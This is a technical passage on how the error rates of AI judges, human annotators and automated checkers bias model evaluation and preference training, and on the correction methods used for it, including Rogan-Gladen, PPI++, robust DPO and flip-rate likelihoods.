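With a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a budget of 200 calibration labels, and a model that gets 10% of its answers right, the first rule assigns 151 labels to wrong answers and the second assigns 186. Compared with an equal split, the rules shorten the interval by about 18% and 24%, respectively. For a model that is right half the time, the gain is at most 2%. But filling a quota of the rarer kind of answer can take many extra labels, because nobody knows which answers are correct until someone has marked them.

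The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid on new test data if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even if the share of correct answers changes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which subtracts the judge's average error instead, can be biased when that share changes. Suppose 75% of the calibration answers are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It wrongly rejects 7.5% of all the answers and wrongly accepts another 7.5%, so its average error is zero. On a test set where only half the answers are correct, the raw pass rate is 60%. PPI leaves the estimate at 60%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct value of 50%.

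This advantage may be smaller in practice. A test set with fewer correct answers usually has harder questions, and a judge will probably make more mistakes on those too.

### How dividing by J magnifies mistakes

Suppose the developer's figure for specificity is off by δ. Since p + Sp − 1 equals πJ, her corrected pass rate is (πJ + δ) / (J + δ). Subtracting the true rate π leaves an error of

(1 − π)δ / (J + δ),

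which is close to the earlier approximation, (1 − π)δ/J, when δ is small.

If half of a model's answers are correct and the assumed specificity is five points too low, a judge with J = 0.6 gives a corrected pass rate that is 4.5 points too low. With J = 0.1, the corrected pass rate is zero, which is 50 points too low.

Sampling error grows in the same way, which is why the variance formula has J² in its denominator. With equally noisy inputs, a judge with J = 0.1 gives an interval six times as wide as one with J = 0.6.

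Testing whether a model's failure rate is below a limit doesn't require dividing by J. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into a raw score instead of correcting the judge's score. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 30% of good answers, J is 0.6, and a limit of 10% becomes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 36% flagged. A small J still weakens the test, because failure rates of 0% and 10% then produce nearly the same raw score.

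When a developer compares two models using the same error rates for both, the false-positive term cancels:

π̂_A − π̂_B = (p_A − p_B) / J.

For any judge that does better than chance, this correction widens the gap between the models' raw scores but cannot change its sign. If the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too, by a larger margin.

### Two models and a reversed ranking

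Fiedler found this failure when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true scores. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Gemma 3 were a new model with no labeled answers.

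In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Pass rate corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Dividing by Qwen's J increased that deficit to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The other judge also reversed the ranking, putting Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 points after.

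Fiedler's discussion emphasises the judges' low specificity on Gemma 3's answers. But the figures for Mistral Large differ by only 5 points in specificity, compared with 24 in sensitivity. The design of the test may have contributed to this, because a judge was counted as wrong if it rejected thin or faulty reasoning that had led a model to the right letter.

The estimate for Qwen was also 14 points too low, even though it used Qwen's own error rates. At those rates, the judge should have accepted about 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it accepted 82.6%. This gap of about 5 points, divided by 0.38, accounts for the whole error.

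Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the comparison almost uninformative. The estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. The judge's J for Gemma 3 was so close to zero that the interval for the model's pass rate ran from 0% to 100%.

The failure was milder in mathematics. The models were nearly tied, with Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen by 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 trailed by 4.6 points in the raw scores and by 8.9 points after the shared correction, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. The correction made a near tie look like a clear win for Qwen, even though J was higher here, at 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen.

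Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. The interval for that difference included zero in both mathematics and engineering, so the check gave no clear warning in either. Yet in engineering, the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. Mistral Large's specificity there was 0.64 when judging Gemma 3 and 0.80 when judging Qwen, but an opposite difference in sensitivity partly offset this gap in J. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer, since a judge can have the same J for two models but very different error rates.

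### Relying on the human labels

*PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter, λ, to prediction-powered inference. For a pass rate, the estimate is

π̂ = (share correct in the calibration set) + λ · (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

Suppose people mark 200 randomly chosen answers and find 54% correct. The judge accepts 63% of those answers but 60% of the test set, which suggests that the 200 answers were slightly better than average. With λ = 0.625, the estimate falls from 54% to about 52%.

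Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With a very large test set, the value that minimises the variance is

λ = π(1 − π)J / (p(1 − p)).

As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The table below uses the variance formulas that Chen and colleagues derive to compare two judges, the first with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and the second with 0.55 for both. It gives approximate 95% margins of error for 200 random human labels, an unlimited test set and a true pass rate of 50%.

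| Method | Judge with J = 0.6 | Judge with J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 points | ±69 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | ±9.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±6.9 points |

Even with the better judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than estimating the pass rate from the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although a random calibration set also gives direct evidence about the pass rate. A model with explicit error rates can also use this evidence. Chen and colleagues show that maximising their joint likelihood of audited and unaudited labels is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

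This waste helps explain some discouraging results for AI judges. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models graded each other's answers on MMLU-Pro. The Rogan-Gladen method needed fewer human labels than marking a random sample directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it didn't need fewer in any pairing. Both counts assume an unlimited supply of free verdicts and an ideal split of the calibration labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct marking. A judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time.

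The best pairing, GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number of human labels by about a third. When the cost of running the judges is included, each of the six successful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Their condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J above 0.71 even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct.

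PPI++ is designed to be at least as precise as the human labels alone, but this may not hold in small samples, where λ is uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models from 41 to 49 human votes per pair, plus the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the standard formula, the human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

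The main drawback of PPI++ is that every model needs its own audit. Fiedler shows that reusing one model's calibration set for another requires λ = 1/J, which reduces PPI++ to the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Auditing ten models with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels, compared with 200 for a shared correction.

In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ did better than the shared correction even when it split the same number of labels between the two models. With Mistral Large, the estimated difference was −0.9 points in mathematics (interval −8.4 to +5.9) and +14.9 points in biology (interval +5.9 to +23.7). The biology estimate ranked the models correctly, but it was about three times the true difference of 4.8 points, which lay outside the interval. Across both judges and two label budgets, three of the four biology intervals excluded the true difference.

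Fiedler attributes these misses to the poor quality of the judges. An unrepresentative calibration set could also explain them. For Gemma 3's biology answers and Mistral Large, the formula gives a λ of only about 0.08, so the estimate of 81% comes almost entirely from the human-marked answers. All four intervals drew on the same third of the questions, so one unlucky split could have affected all of them.

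### What a prior on judge accuracy adds

A prior can use audits of other models without assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, tested this idea for win rates by fitting the Dawid-Skene model with Beta priors on each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the chance that a judge prefers model A's text when people do, and specificity is the chance that it prefers model B's when people do.

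Without any human labels, they used a Beta(2, 1) prior, which mildly favours accurate judges. They also tried a prior based on human labels for a different pair of models with a similar raw win rate. They scaled this second prior down to the weight of two imaginary answers, so that it would not be overconfident. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Raw judge scores | Beta(2, 1) prior | Prior from another pair |
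|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 13.8 | not tested |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.6 | not tested |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 18.8 | not tested |

The borrowed prior beat the generic one on all three datasets where both were available, but on HANNA it only reduced the error to roughly that of the raw scores. Gao and colleagues advise against borrowing a prior when no similar comparison is available. When people labelled comparisons between the same two models, both the Dawid-Skene model and a simpler sampling method generally improved on the raw scores once about 30% of the comparisons had labels. The judges for the first three datasets were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are far weaker than current models. The results cover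 only point estimates, so they don't show whether the posterior intervals were wide enough.

Fiedler's biology data show how wide a prior might have to be to reflect the real uncertainty. Suppose a developer has audited only Qwen and uses its specificity of 0.395 for Gemma 3, but allows Gemma 3's sensitivity to range from 0.70 to 0.99. Gemma 3's raw pass rate of 69.9% then corresponds to a true rate between 24% and 99%. With this prior, the developer would not have confidently reversed the ranking, but could not have determined which model was better.

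A hierarchical prior, like the one for laboratories in the Santa Clara analysis, is a compromise between shared and separate error rates. A developer who has audited the same judge on twenty models could estimate reasonably well how much the judge's error rates vary between models. Even a small audit of the judge on the new model would then narrow the interval further.

Priors can also allow for disagreement among the people who supply the trusted labels. If three people call an answer correct and one calls it wrong, the model in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) draws the probability that the answer is correct from Beta(3.5, 1.5), which has a mean of 70%, rather than treating the majority vote as certain. It then estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity with that uncertainty included.

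### Multicalibration and errors that depend on the answer

All the corrections based on sensitivity and specificity assume class-conditional errors, at least within each model's answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to drop this assumption. Its method, CaLLM, uses a judge's stated confidence that people will prefer one answer to another. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people prefer the first answer in 70% of the cases where the judge's confidence in that answer is 70%. It is multicalibrated if this also holds approximately within many groups at once, such as comparisons where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family.

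CaLLM starts with comparisons that people have labelled. For each one, it gives an algorithm the judge's confidence and an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing how the two answers differ. The algorithm looks for groups of comparisons where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, and adjusts it. The developer doesn't need to name the groups in advance, as long as the embedding captures the pattern of errors.

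The researchers tested CaLLM on five preference datasets, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge. It reduced calibration errors related to answer order, answer length and model family by medians of about 64%, 60% and 46%, respectively. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Giving the algorithm explicit group labels reduced the length-related error by another 32% on average, so a developer who already suspects that length matters has reason to include it as a label.

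CaLLM needs many more human labels than a simple audit. The datasets ranged from 709 to about 74,000 comparisons, and the method learned from four fifths of them in each round. Gains were largest on the biggest datasets. On the smallest, calibration errors related to order and model family were still about 12% to 13%. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and a bias can remain if the embedding captures neither the group nor the pattern of errors. The paper proves that calibrating on the available features cannot, in general, remove such a bias.

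Multicalibration also loses the main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which still works when the share of good answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Multicalibration estimates how likely people are to prefer an answer given the judge's verdict, and that probability depends on how often such answers are better. A score calibrated on one set of answers would therefore be too high on a set with fewer good ones, even with the same error rates, unless the features captured the difference between the sets.

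## Preference comparisons with an assumed flip rate

Open-ended answers are often hard to mark as right or wrong, so developers ask people or a judge which of two answers is better, and train models on many of these comparisons. If developers assume the wrong labelling error rate, they change how the model behaves, but they don't see an impossible result, such as a negative pass rate, that would reveal the mistake.

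### From choices to a trained model

Training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward. A person prefers answer A to answer B with probability h(d), where the margin d is A's reward minus B's, and h is the logistic curve from the farm injury regressions. This probability is 50% at a margin of 0 and 90% at a margin of 2.2.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to the recorded choices. Each choice adds a loss of ℓ(d) = −log h(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score. This loss is small if the model already scores the chosen answer much higher. Developers then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

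Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the choices themselves. It uses the same loss, but defines an answer's reward as

β · log(P(answer) / P₀(answer)),

where P is the probability that the policy writes the answer, P₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the annotator clicked the wrong answer, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

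In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistaken answers by assuming a fixed 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random answers are wrong half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

### One flip rate instead of two error rates

Let ε be the flip rate, and count "A is better" as the positive outcome. An annotator who reverses a share ε of all true preferences then has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1 − ε, so Youden's J is 1 − 2ε. If people would choose A with probability p when they make no mistakes, the share of recorded choices for A is

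q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is the equation for the raw pass rate with a single error rate.

A single flip rate is reasonable because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that swapping the answers also swaps the label. Suppose the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but get half of the other 20% wrong. If a developer then randomly shuffles the answers in each pair, the flip rate becomes 10% whether the better answer comes first or second.

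Shuffling does not help if the errors depend on the answers themselves. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. This annotator makes mistakes only when GPT-3's answer is better, wherever it appears on the screen. A single flip rate averages over this case-dependent error.

### The robust and conservative losses

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted a loss that equals the loss on the true labels when averaged over possible flips. Consider a mixture a·ℓ(d) + b·ℓ(−d), with d measured in favour of the recorded choice. The record is right with probability 1 − ε, so on average the true preference gets a weight of (1 − ε)a + εb, and its reverse gets (1 − ε)b + εa. Setting the first weight to 1 and the second to 0 gives

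robust loss = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(d) − ε·ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Like the Rogan-Gladen estimator, this formula subtracts the expected errors and divides by J. Both corrections also increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

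The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)·ℓ(d) + ε·ℓ(−d).

Conservative DPO trains the policy to be only 1 − ε sure of each label, where ε is the assumed flip rate. But the recorded labels already include the flips, so this loss lowers the weight on the true preference a second time. If 20% of labels are flipped and ε is set to 0.2, plain DPO gives the true preference an average weight of 0.8, and conservative DPO gives it 0.68.

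The table shows what a flexible model would learn from each loss, given unlimited data, about comparisons where people would choose A 80% of the time if they made no mistakes. Both corrections assume a flip rate of 20%.

| | True flip rate 20% | True flip rate 10% | No flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Conservative loss | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Robust loss | 80% | 90% | 100% |

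The robust loss is exactly correct when the assumed flip rate matches the true rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write positive film reviews, using comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random. With the correct rate, robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and the conservative loss reached 0.83.

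Nobody knows the true flip rate in real data, so robust DPO was tested with four values of ε on a set of human preferences about dialogue, and 0.1 worked best. With that value, it raised the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51% over its starting version, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

### Assuming 20% when the truth is 10%

The robust loss turns an overestimated flip rate into overconfidence. With an assumed ε of 0.2, it gives each recorded choice a weight of 1.333 and the reverse choice a weight of −0.333. If only 10% of labels are really flipped, the average weights are:

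- true preference: 0.9 × 1.333 + 0.1 × (−0.333) = 1.167
- its reverse: 0.9 × (−0.333) + 0.1 × 1.333 = −0.167

For a comparison where everyone would choose the same answer if they made no mistakes, the weights on ℓ(d) and ℓ(−d) should be 1 and 0, but the average loss is 1.167·ℓ(d) − 0.167·ℓ(−d). As the margin d grows, ℓ(d) shrinks to zero while ℓ(−d) grows roughly linearly. The average loss therefore falls without limit, and no finite margin minimizes it.

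Less one-sided comparisons have a finite optimum, but it is too confident, like the 90% in the table. With these two rates, there is no finite optimum once the true preference is stronger than 87.5%. In the corresponding case, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible prevalence, but here the developer sees only a very confident model.

Underestimating the flip rate is less dangerous because the loss still has a minimum, though some of the bias remains. If the true rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 10%, the reverse preference has an average weight of 0.125, compared with 0.2 without correction.

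Even the correct flip rate can cause trouble when a policy is flexible enough to fit each comparison separately, because at ε = 0.2 the weights on a single label are still 1.333 and −0.333. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the strength of DPO's push on each comparison. This addition is one third at ε = 0.2, and it does not shrink as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. In practice, only limits on training or on the policy stop the margin from growing.

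### Putting the flip rate in the likelihood

A Bayesian analysis would start from the probability of the recorded choice, as in the farm injury regressions. Its loss for one comparison is

−log[(1 − ε)·h(d) + ε·h(−d)].

The probability in brackets always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.2 the loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61, and its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased because its average differs from the loss on clean labels. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that both losses have their minimum at the same point when the flip rates are correct. The conservative loss lacks this property.

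A bounded loss does not correct a wrong flip rate. With ε fixed at 0.2, the likelihood would give the same 90% as the robust loss in the middle column of the table. A prior lets the data change the estimate of ε. All comparisons share the same ε, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities at each value of ε, then averages the product over the prior.

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one excellent and one terrible answer, and choose the excellent one 900 times. If nobody would prefer a terrible answer on purpose, the other 100 choices are flips, and a Beta(20, 80) prior on the flip rate ε, with mean 20%, becomes Beta(120, 980), with mean about 11%. The preference probability averaged over this distribution is still bounded, because it is bounded for each value of ε.

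Ordinary comparisons are less informative, because a 90% share for A could mean a unanimous preference with a 10% flip rate or a 90% preference with no flips. As with food stamps, only the shape of the logistic curve could distinguish these cases. A developer should therefore include some comparisons with an obvious answer, although people may make fewer mistakes on those than on hard ones.

### What correction achieves when flips are random

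Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these methods in simulations where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They measured the angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how well the model ranks answers, and the relative error, which also includes error in the weights' overall scale. They ran 100 simulations in each of 12 settings at each flip rate, and tuned every method on a separate set of clean labels.

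Their own method gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the fitted model's prediction clearly conflicts with the label.

| Method | Relative error, no flips | Relative error, 10–40% random flips | Angle, random flips | Angle, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
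| Plain DPO | 0.16 | 0.63 | 22° | 34° |
| Robust loss | 0.45 | 0.41 | 22° | 34° |
| Likelihood with one flip rate | 0.31 | 0.39 | 21° | 33° |
| Reliability weights | 0.18 | 0.38 | 22° | 32° |
| True labels | 0.16 | 0.16 | 9° | 9° |

When flips were independent of the features, the corrections reduced the relative error by more than a third but hardly changed the angle. Such flips shrink all the estimated weights by about the same factor, much as class-conditional errors shrink every slope in a linear regression. Correction can undo the shrinkage and make the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it cannot recover the information lost to the flips.

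Having to assume a positive flip rate made methods less accurate on clean data. With no flips, the robust loss had almost three times the error of plain DPO. Its error was also higher on clean labels than on labels with 10% flips, where it was 0.22.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on finding individual flips. Suppose the true probability of choosing A is 90%, and a label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped. Even someone who knew that probability exactly would misclassify the label 10% of the time. If the true probability is 60%, the error rate is 40%, because a flipped label on a close comparison looks just like an ordinary choice of the less popular answer.

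They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 comparisons, randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels. The robust and conservative losses used the true flip rate. A separate reward model judged each policy against one that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
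| Plain DPO | 50% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| Conservative loss | not tested | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| Robust loss | not tested | 49% | 47% | 40% |
| PLC-DPO | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Reliability weights | 53% | 53% | 54% | 55% |

The robust loss undid part of the damage, and the conservative loss made it worse. The two methods that adjust individual comparisons did best, but probably not because they found the flips, since both also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, was no better than chance at directing its corrections to flipped labels, yet it won as often as the reliability weights. The weights were better targeted, but they flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels they flagged were correct. Much of the gain may come from training less aggressively on labels to which the model assigns low probability.

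### Flips that depend on the comparison

In the last column of the simulation table, the features had skewed distributions, and the flips were concentrated on comparisons with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. Every method's angle error rose above 30 degrees. Assuming a single flip rate did little to reduce the error, for the same reason that a constant specificity failed on the farm injury reports. The reliability weights did slightly better on average, but at a flip rate of 40% they were no better than plain DPO.

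Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such flips in simulated robots. A scripted teacher compared pairs of short movements by their true scores, and the researchers then flipped some of its choices. They trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters or reverses labels that its reward model strongly contradicts. The table gives the average final scores, where higher is better, with 30% of labels flipped:

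| Where the flips occur | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Where the reward model sees little difference | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Where the movements are similar | 517 | 381 | 214 |

Case-dependent flips lowered scores more than random flips did for two robots and less for the third. The scores are averages of only five runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the individual figures are rough. At a flip rate of 10%, case-dependent flips gave lower scores than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons.

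Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to remove noise, and report that RIME often lost. It failed to come first in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. But if all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts against RIME.

The harm from label errors depends on which comparisons they affect. When a small vision-language model chose between images of a pole balancing on a cart, 46% of its choices were wrong. The agent trained on those choices still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. A larger model made only 7% errors, but the agent trained on its choices did worse than one trained with random flips at the same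 rate (−158 compared with −22), although the researchers ran the larger models only once.

A developer who suspects that the flip probability varies between comparisons can model that variation. In flipping-aware DPO, Xu and colleagues replace the single ε in the likelihood with a logistic regression that predicts each comparison's flip probability. The regression's inputs are the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are under the policy, and the policy's implicit rewards for them. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

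To test the method, they used a similar logistic model to choose which labels to flip. They then gave flipping-aware DPO only the length features, so that its model of the flips was incomplete. The table shows how often a policy based on Pythia-1B preferred the right answer on clean test comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
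| Plain DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| Conservative loss | 67% | 63% | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| Robust loss | 70% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

At a 40% flip rate, the robust loss performed worse than both plain DPO and chance. The effect was similar but smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, with 65% for plain DPO, 64% for the robust loss and 79% for flipping-aware DPO.

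These large gains may not carry over to human mistakes, because the features completely determined the simulated flips, which followed a pattern the method was designed to learn. The quality of the generated text also improved much less than accuracy. At 40% flips on UltraFeedback, flipping-aware DPO had a win rate of 70% against the starting model, compared with 67% for the conservative loss.

The theory is also partly circular. Xu and colleagues prove that the learned policy is correct if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip regression converges to the correct values if the policy's preferences are correct. With real data, the flip probabilities and the policy's preferences are both wrong at the start.

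Flipping-aware DPO also leaves out the most familiar kind of bias, a preference for longer answers. Its length features are the average of the two answers' lengths and the absolute difference between them, which stay the same when the answers swap places. The regression can fit a higher error rate when the lengths differ, but it assigns the same flip probability whether the longer or the shorter answer is better. To allow for mistakes that favour the longer answer, an analyst would need separate sensitivity and specificity for "the longer answer is better", with a prior on each.

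### When a flip is not an error

Luo and colleagues describe a case in which no method can recover the true preferences from the labels alone. Suppose the true preferences follow one set of feature weights, and the flipped labels are exactly those where a second set of weights would give the opposite answer. If preferences are strong, the recorded labels match those of an accurate annotator who holds the second set of preferences. For example, an annotator who values brevity could produce the same labels as one who prefers detailed answers but keeps choosing the shorter one by mistake.

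*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and signal if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

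The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to labelling error, because an annotator may have overlooked a false statement. But two annotators may also both notice the mistake and disagree about how much it matters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) concludes from such results that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. This share is uncertain, because the researchers inferred people's reasons from the answers and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

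A flip-rate correction treats all of this disagreement as error. Suppose 60% of people sincerely prefer A, 40% sincerely prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the corrected preference for A is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%. With a rate of 40%, it is 100%, so the model would learn that everyone prefers A. A prior centred on 40% would lead to much the same conclusion. No single label is correct in this case, but a model could learn the 60–40 split.

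Standard reward models already tend to hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and still by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. A reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings, instead of one number, was better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones. Many datasets make even this distinction impossible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that major public ones contain only one annotator's choice or a single consensus label for each pair.

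Some labels may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and often gave a different answer months later. In data on how harmful people find various prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random flips would only pull the ratings towards the middle, but the researchers found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions.

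Asking the same person twice is a better basis for a prior on ε than counting disagreements between people. Someone who slips at random 10% of the time will contradict herself on 18% of repeated comparisons. In the 60–40 example, where nobody slips, people never contradict themselves, but two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. Repeated questions cannot detect a stable misunderstanding, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive" will still answer consistently.

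## Reinforcement learning against a checker with estimated error rates

In mathematics and programming, a checker can mark each new answer right or wrong as the policy generates it during training, so developers don't have to collect preferences in advance. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although the checkers make mistakes too. A developer who knows a checker's approximate error rates could apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to every reward. But in the method used to train most open reasoning models, the correction does little more than change how fast the policy learns.

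### From verdicts to updates

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, often five to eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
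4. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the checker accepts five of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.375 before division by the standard deviation, and each rejected one has −0.625. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

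Error rates vary widely between checkers. The table's figures for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, come from Gupta and Joshi. The others are for reward models that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) turned into checkers in *Noise-corrected GRPO* by accepting every answer with a positive score.

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
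| Language-model judge (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (school mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (school mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Rule checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Cai, Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3 (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025).

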